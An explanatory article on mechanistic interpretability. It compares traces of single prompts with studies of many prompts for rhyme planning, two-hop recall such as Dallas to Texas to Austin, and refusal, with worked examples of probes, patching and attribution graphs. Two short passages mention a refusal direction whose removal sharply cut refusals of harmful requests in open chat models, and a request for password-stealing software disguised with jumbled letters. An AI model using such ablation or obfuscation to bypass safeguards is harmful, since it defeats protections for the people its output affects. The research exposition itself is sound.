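# Single traced prompts and studies of many prompts as evidence on planning, two-hop recall and refusal in language models

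## What one traced prompt and a study of many prompts each measure

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It scores every word or word fragment that could come next in a passage, adds one of the more likely ones, and repeats. Training sets the billions of numbers that determine those scores. Engineers don't write the procedures that the trained network follows, and these are hard to recover from the numbers alone. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these procedures by examining the computations inside a model and how they produce its output.

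A *trace* is an account of the internal steps a model takes from one prompt (the text it receives) to the next word, together with the experiments that check that account. A *population study* applies one fixed measurement to hundreds or thousands of prompts and reports a rate or an average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction between work on the circuit behind a single query and work on the circuit behind a capability, which is defined by a dataset of queries. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces some behaviour.

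### Three behaviours

Researchers have studied rhyming, two-step factual recall and refusal both by tracing single prompts and by studying many. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced all three in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

In the rhyming example, the model received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A language model produces one word at a time, so it could have improvised, writing a sensible line and finding a rhyme only when it reached the end. It could also have represented "rabbit" before starting the line, and that representation could have shaped the words leading up to it.

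The recall example is the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas, which is the *bridge entity*, the middle answer that the prompt never states. A model might also identify Texas in its internal computation without writing the word. But sentences that mention both Dallas and Austin are presumably common in training text, so a model could produce the same answer through a *shortcut*, a memorised link between the two cities.

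For refusal, the prompt was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. It writes advertisements for either product alone, so some part of the computation must respond to the combination.

### Inside the model

Claude, like the models behind ChatGPT, is a *transformer*. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The line break between two lines of verse is also a token, and it will be important for rhyming. At each token's position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a plain encoding of the token.

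The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. A layer does not replace a vector. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result, so that the running total at each position, the *residual stream*, works as a shared channel between early and late layers. If h is the residual stream, a single layer does this:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

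Attention moves information between positions. In the Dallas sentence, the model computes the next word at the final token, "is", so attention has to carry what the model computes at "Dallas" to that position. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, and much of a model's retrieval of facts seems to happen in the MLPs. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token, called its *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

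These intermediate numbers, which differ from prompt to prompt, are the model's *activations*. Interpreting them one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units inside the model that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". A trace maps the features active on one prompt and estimates how strongly each one raises or lowers the others.

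### Reading and changing activations

Four techniques recur throughout this literature. A *probe* only reads activations, while patching, ablation and steering change them.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, to test whether a layer carries the sentiment of a film review, the researcher collects that layer's activations on many labelled reviews, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means the information is there. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, and one check is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much worse it does. The more serious limit is that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its success doesn't show whether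 the model uses that information.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information about the landmark that the model goes on to use. Repeating this over layers and positions maps where the model uses such information, but the map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them does not reveal the parts of the model that handle English or locations. To find where the model represents the language, a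 researcher would patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between rhyme information that can be read from a model's activations and rhyme information that the model uses. If a couplet's first line ends in "fright" and the model's completion ends in "night", a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode "night" there much better than at other positions. The position is a "causally active planning site" only if patching in activations from a run with a different target rhyme redirects the couplet to that rhyme.

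*Ablation* removes something, such as a feature, a component or a direction, to see what changes. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Both need a vector to work with, and the commonest recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and subtract the averages:

r = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

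Dividing r by its length gives a vector u of length 1. The product h · u measures how far an activation h extends along that direction, and subtracting this component removes it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Steering uses h′ = h + αr, where the number α sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, and the concept is the sentiment of film reviews. Two positive reviews produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two negative reviews produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the positive reviews score 6.4 and 6.0 and the negative ones 1.4 and 1.0, so a probe that classifies scores above 3.7 as positive gets all four right. A new review has activation (5, 5).

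| Intervention on the new review | Activation | Score along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Remove the component along u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patch in the component from the negative review (3, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Steer by subtracting r | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

Removal does not make the review neutral here, because it sets the score to 0, which is below both negative reviews and outside the range of the four examples. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that, in general, zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that replacing a value with its average over a dataset (3.7 in this case) is slightly more principled.

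Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran experiments of this sort on small open models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means pointed in almost exactly the same direction as a linear probe (a cosine similarity of 99%). Ablating a sentiment direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real film reviews. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping the component along the difference of means flipped the predicted sentiment for 82% of reviews built from a fixed template. The same method, applied to the same concept in the same model, flipped it for 17% of reviews from a standard collection of real ones.

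### Four claims about a mechanism

Suppose researchers find features that lead from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Someone who reports that "language models recall facts in two steps" could mean any of the following, and the evidence for each is different.

1. *Existence*: the mechanism operates on at least one prompt.
2. *Prevalence*: it operates on a certain share of a stated class of prompts.
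3. *Necessity*: the behaviour fails, or gets worse, without it.
4. *Generality across models*: other models have it too.

The claim that a mechanism exists is the most modest and the easiest to establish. Measuring how common it is requires a class of prompts to count over and a rule for when the mechanism counts as operating. Barez and colleagues define one such measure, coverage, as the share of prompts on which intervening on the proposed components changes the model's performance by at least some threshold. Coverage therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

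For necessity they compare average performance with and without the component:

necessity = 1 − (average score with the component ablated) / (average score of the intact model)

If ablation lowers the average score from 0.8 to 0.4, necessity is 0.5. This could happen because every answer's score halved, or because half the scores fell to zero and the rest did not change. In the second case, the component is indispensable on some prompts and irrelevant on the others, but the average does not show how many prompts depend on it.

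Necessity tests can also miss a working component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the problem as an OR gate, in which either of two components can do the job alone, so removing one seems to have no effect. Some real models contain backup components that become active only when the usual ones are disabled, and in one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If ablating a component changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the component was inactive in the ordinary run. Patching in the opposite direction, from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

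Whether a circuit generalizes across models depends on what makes a circuit in one model "the same" as a circuit in another, which is not obvious. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, offers five possible senses. Two circuits might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the model's internal geometry. Circuits can match in one sense but not another. Trott examined attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly all of them, but their depth in the network varied considerably more. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a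 Single Direction*, make a claim about the first sense, shared function. In each of 13 open chat models they found a direction, different for each model, whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

### What each kind of evidence covers

A trace by itself is evidence that a mechanism exists in one model on one prompt. If the researchers also suppress the features involved and the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the features are necessary for the output on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs" and as a biased sample. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

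Tracing more prompts and counting those that show a mechanism would not straightforwardly establish how common the mechanism is, either. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned with features that the tool failed to capture. The count therefore depends on both how often the model plans and how often the tool detects it.

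A rate measured over many prompts is evidence of how common something is, often a behaviour. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, completes couplets with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. That figure fits planning and improvisation equally well. Rates from interventions are more direct evidence about mechanism, because they record how often changing one thing inside the model changes the output. They can support the claim that the thing changed is necessary, on average, over the prompts in the study, and repeating the measurement in several models gives some evidence of generality. But an intervention on one direction or one position leaves most of the route from prompt to answer undescribed, and it doesn't justify conclusions about prompts of a different kind, as the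 82% and 17% for film reviews illustrate.

An accurate trace of one prompt may not represent other prompts of its kind, and an accurate rate across many prompts may not show how the model gets its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and a careful trace of one correct answer shows the Texas step. Both results are consistent with the model using the two-step route for all 80 answers, or only for the traced one, with memorised links producing the other 79. Comparing real studies is harder, because most of the published traces come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and most of the population studies use other models. When a trace and a population study seem to disagree, the difference may come from the prompts or the models.

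## How a single prompt is traced

The traces of the couplet, the Dallas question and the refused advertisement all come from one method, which Anthropic published in two papers in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained the method and tested it, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build a substitute for part of the model that is easier to interpret, trace a prompt through it, and then check that the original model behaves as the trace implies.

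### A substitute for the MLPs

The substitute is a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network trained to approximate the outputs of a model's MLP layers from the same inputs. It does this with features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Anthropic's version, the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

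If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) holds the pattern that one feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero, which keeps most features silent. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write there:

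ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrices to bring ŷ close to the real MLP output, with a penalty for active features.

The CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at any token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has a lower error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features.

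A harder test is to replace the MLPs with the CLT and check whether the model still ranks the same next word first. This is difficult partly because an error at one layer distorts the input to the next, so errors compound. In the 18-layer model, the top word stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts where the original model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases that would have raised the score. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose CLT reconstructs less accurately.

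### From substitute to graph

The substitute model picks the right word only half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining one particular word, so the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the gap between each MLP output and the CLT's estimate, and add the gap back as a fixed quantity called an *error node*. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that keep activations at a manageable size.

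By construction, the local replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing has a practical benefit: the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next words. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

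A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) adds up every route by which what s writes can reach what t reads, through the residual stream or the frozen attention, without passing through another feature. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the substitute accounts for them.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes to this answer, one from Jordan's name through basketball features and the other from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general. The example below is a miniature version with three features, one error node and invented numbers.

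| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" → "basketball" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node → "basketball" feature | | | 1 |
| "basketball" feature → output "basketball" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "Michael Jordan" → output "basketball" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "say a sport" → output "basketball" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The edges into the "basketball" feature sum to 3. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, its activation is also 3. The edges into the output give the word "basketball" a logit of 5. Setting the "Michael Jordan" feature to zero lowers the logit by 1 directly. It also lowers the "basketball" feature from 3 to 1, which takes another 2 off the logit, so the graph implies a fall from 5 to 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the "basketball" feature would switch off and the logit would fall to 1.

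### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so an algorithm prunes them. It ranks nodes by their influence on the output over all routes. It ignores the signs of the edges and expresses each edge as a share of the total input to the node it enters. It then multiplies the shares along each route to the output and adds up the results. In the example, "Michael Jordan" supplies 0.2 of the output directly and two thirds of the input to the "basketball" feature, which supplies 0.6 of the output. The influence of "Michael Jordan" is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6. The "basketball" feature also scores 0.6, and "say a sport" and the error node score 0.2 each.

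The default setting keeps the top-ranked nodes that together make up at most 80% of the total. Here it keeps "Michael Jordan" and "basketball", which make up 75%, and drops "say a sport", although that feature contributes a fifth of the logit. The pruned graph therefore shows a chain from Jordan to basketball but omits the second route.

On real prompts, default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour than the full graph. For their graphs of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged key nodes by hand so that they would survive pruning.

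The same arithmetic gives a *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. If both starting features in the example get all their input from tokens, the score is 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues present one graph as representative of the 18-layer model. Before pruning, it scores 0.61, so about two fifths of the influence starts from error nodes.

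A substitute model can have a higher replacement score and still match the original model's predictions less closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the score with measures of how closely a transcoder imitates MLP outputs, and separates both from whether the substitute as a whole predicts the same words as the original. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. The predictions moved closer, with the divergence between them falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

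A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes. The researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the words it promotes. They then group features with similar roles into *supernodes*, the boxes in the published diagrams. In one prompt, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the initial D mattered. Some groups are looser, such as their "Michael Jordan" supernode, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

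Lindsey and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found no procedure that produced all the groupings they needed. A published diagram therefore depends on human judgement about which differences between features matter, and that judgement can be wrong. In arithmetic, they could check a feature against every possible sum of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several features. They had labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. However, they finalised their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not have redrawn the groups to fit the results.

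Grouping also makes it harder to follow a mechanism from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Different features played the same role on different prompts, so searching every graph for the same feature would probably underestimate how often a mechanism occurs.

### Testing the graph on the original model

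The findings so far describe only the substitute model. To test whether they hold in the original model, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features there and compare the effects on other features and on the output with what the graph implies.

For the prompt 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one set of routes for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size was still right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. These outputs show that the graph was right about the separate routes but only a rough guide to the effect of suppressing part of one.

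Some agreement between graph and intervention is less informative because the standard technique, *constrained patching*, guarantees it. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its altered output at each layer in turn could count its effect several times. The researchers instead choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range once, and hold them at those values. The original model runs freely only after the last layer in the range.

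Within the range, the model cannot respond to an intervention. Suppose the "basketball" feature in the example reads from layer 8, and a researcher suppresses "Michael Jordan" up to that layer. The "basketball" feature must then fall from 3 to 1, because the experiment repeats the calculation behind the edge, with the same weights and the same frozen attention. The test is whether the weakened "basketball" feature then lowers the logit. It may not, because mechanisms missing from the graph may make up for the loss, or the later step may not exist in the original model. For this reason Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

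When Ameisen and colleagues measure how an intervention affects the output, they usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also often need to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. In the acronym prompt, reversing the feature for the middle letter A had a minor effect, which became clear only at five times that strength. An intervention that strong is good evidence that the features can drive the output, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed in the ordinary run.

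Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. These ablations used constrained patching, so some of the agreement may come from the method itself. The researchers also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

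### What a trace can miss

A graph's largest omission is why attention moved information between positions; it records only what information moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to features active just after that option's letter, but did not show how the model chose 1945. They report many cases in which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless". Interventions do not explain the attention patterns either, because the researchers also hold them fixed during interventions.

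The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity decides the outcome. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan does not show this suppression unless the researcher already suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

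Error nodes can block a trace completely. In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with jumbled letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also omit steps that the model takes. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a transcoder that handles each layer separately shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over many layers. The CLT merges the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so its graph does not show this reinforcement. Counting the steps in a CLT graph therefore does not give the number of steps in the model.

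The last filter is the choice of what to publish. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They attribute the bias in their published sample to "the limitations of our tools". Prompts are more likely to drop out if attention is decisive or if their wording is unlike the CLT's training text, so the quarter that yielded insight is not a random sample of the prompts tried.

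Labour also limits the number of traces. When the method works, a trained person can get an overall picture of a trace in one or two hours, and validating it can take longer.

### Tracing open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat any of this on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can trace open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library in May 2025, with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the features of language models. The library builds a graph from a single prompt and supports labelling, grouping and intervention. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the library and use it to reproduce the main result of the Dallas trace in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen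 and colleagues reviewed the field, though someone must interpret and test a graph before it can serve as evidence.

Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training them, but most users start from transcoders that others have trained. The documentation of *circuit-tracer* lists sets for models as large as Gemma-3 27B. For the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families it lists only per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. These take less compute to train but generally capture less. On the prompt for which the CLT graph scored 0.61, the per-layer graph scored 0.37. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used per-layer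 transcoders for its Qwen-3 circuits. If a mechanism appears in a graph of Haiku but not in one of Qwen-3, the difference may come from the transcoders rather than the models.

By 2026, researchers had begun to address the lack of information about attention in these graphs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could produce graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with nodes for attention as well as MLPs. For each attention node, the interface lists the features that led the model to attend from one position to another, information that the multiple-choice trace lacked. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect. This cut the time to compute a graph from hours to minutes, but the graph describes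 the retrained model rather than the original.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a graph back from a probe's score rather than from the next word, to find which features make a concept readable on a given prompt. Researchers who have measured a probe's accuracy over many prompts can then use such graphs to explain what the probe is detecting on individual prompts.

Interpretation is still largely manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features into supernodes with less human labour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes a circuit for every example in its sets of simple planning tasks but interprets only a subset by hand. For the rest, it uses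 a fixed rule that counts a feature as relevant to planning if it is active at the prompt's last position and either promotes the planned word or has that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts.

Computing time also keeps samples small, because each graph requires a full run of the replacement model and a separate calculation for every active feature at every token. For this reason, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares four transcoder designs, describes scoring their graphs on 100 prompts as "a substantial evaluation". Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to merge the circuits for many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

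## The intermediate step in two-hop recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both feed into a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and the shortcut on this prompt.

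### Testing the Dallas trace

To test the branches in Haiku itself, they set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on Texas. The outputs changed as the graph implies. With the Dallas features suppressed, Haiku named the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that were not capitals. So the model seems to work out separately which state the question is about and what kind of answer it needs, then combine them.

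The researchers then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California and Sacramento replacing Texas and Austin. Next, they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the later part of the computation must be able to take a state as input and find its capital.

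Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for entities other than US states, and some of these had to be injected more strongly to change the output. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt, which asks about a state.

The swap is evidence that the Texas route can determine the answer, but like other strong interventions, it doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on that route.

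### The same circuit in other models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", in Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. Texas features became active before "say Austin" features. This graph, too, had direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

Both traces used transcoders, so the Texas step could in principle be an artifact of the tool. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the output for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers already knew Haiku's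 groups and chose the 23 neurons by hand, so they could have favored neurons that matched. The intervention results are harder to attribute to this selection. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name other states' capitals, and changing any group except "state" changed the top answer.

They then scaled a single "say a capital" neuron up and down on 50 questions of the same type. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. So when the second step fails, the model often produces the bridge entity, here the state. In *ADAG*, which automates the grouping of neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the circuits in Haiku, a second closed model and Llama as very similar.

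### How often the bridge entity is present

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 prompts on the Dallas pattern, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with another country, and traced them in Gemma-2 2B. GPT-5 mini described the features in each pruned graph and grouped them, producing a group for the right state or country on 97 prompts. The researchers checked the other three graphs by hand and found suitable features in two, so only one lacked the bridge entity.

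GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers when it grouped the features, which may have helped it identify a group as "Texas", although it was instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions. The larger limitation is that all 100 prompts ask for a capital in almost the same words.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 on a much more varied set of 45,595 prompts. The prompts cover 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

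Their test of the first hop treats the residual stream in the middle of the model as if it were the final layer's output, a technique known as the logit lens. At the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", they calculated

R(ℓ) = log P(ℓ)(first token of "Stevie Wonder")

where P(ℓ) is the distribution over next tokens that layer ℓ would give. They compared this *entity recall score* with the score on a prompt that no longer describes Stevie Wonder. In one version they changed the song to "Thriller", and in another they changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". The original prompt passes if its score is higher. If the probability of "Stevie" is 4% on the original and 1% on the altered prompt, that is a pass, but so is 1.1% against 1%.

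A model that ignored the description would pass about half the time. With the song changed, the pass rate at the best layer was 71% for the 7B model, 72% for the 13B and 78% for the 70B. With the relation changed, it was 63%, 64% and 76%. Because prompts can pass by chance, these rates are not the shares of prompts on which the models recalled the entity. If a prompt always passes when the model recalls the entity and passes half the time otherwise, a pass rate of 78% corresponds to recall on 56% of prompts, and 71% to recall on 42%.

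In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a method called Patchscopes to try to read out the bridge entity as text. They took the activation at the last token of the first hop, such as "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and inserted it into a second prompt of short descriptions of named things. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the activation contained the bridge entity. They tested questions that a model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

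| Model | Bridge entity decoded, right answers | Bridge entity decoded, wrong answers | Mean first layer, right answers | Mean first layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

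The first step of the Dallas account therefore recurs across many relations and several model families. The rates differ, but they were measured in different ways. Patchscopes can miss information that is present, while a graph may include a Texas feature that is only weakly active. In the table, the bridge entity appears almost as often when the model answers incorrectly as when it answers correctly, and in two models it appears at least as often. Finding the bridge entity inside a model is thus weak evidence that the model will answer correctly.

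### Whether the answer depends on it

Yang and colleagues tested the second hop by strengthening the model's recall of the bridge entity slightly and checking whether the output moved in the right direction. The right direction here is towards the model's own answer to the simpler prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₁ is the distribution over next tokens for the simple prompt and p₂ the one for the two-hop prompt, the *consistency score* is

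C = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger the worse one distribution predicts the other. A higher C means that the two answers are more alike. The score can register a second hop even when the model has the mother's name wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way on both prompts.

They then changed the residual stream h at one layer and one position:

h′ = h + α ∇R(h)

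The gradient ∇R(h) is the direction that raises the recall score fastest. A prompt passes if C starts to rise as α increases from zero. At the best layer, 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts passed for the three model sizes, compared with 50% in a model with random weights. The same rough correction as before reduces these figures to 28%, 30% and 22% of prompts.

The first hop became more common from the 7B to the 70B model, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain an earlier observation that larger models improve faster on single facts than on combining them. All three models date from 2023, and the trend may not hold for much larger or newer ones.

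Results varied widely between relation types, which the averages don't show. On prompts asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, every model passed the first-hop test (with the anthem changed) at least 92% of the time and the second-hop test at least 82% of the time. Other types gave weak evidence or almost none. Yang and colleagues write that the models used the two-hop pathway on more than 80% of prompts for up to 23% of relation types. But 80% is the threshold for each hop separately. For both hops together they required 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and 12 of the 52 types met this in the 70B model.

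Across all the prompts, the 7B model passed both tests at most 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were unrelated, their peak pass rates of 71% and 64% would give a joint rate of about 45%. This comparison is rough because the peaks are at different layers, but it gives little evidence that the model is more likely to use the bridge entity on prompts where it recalls it.

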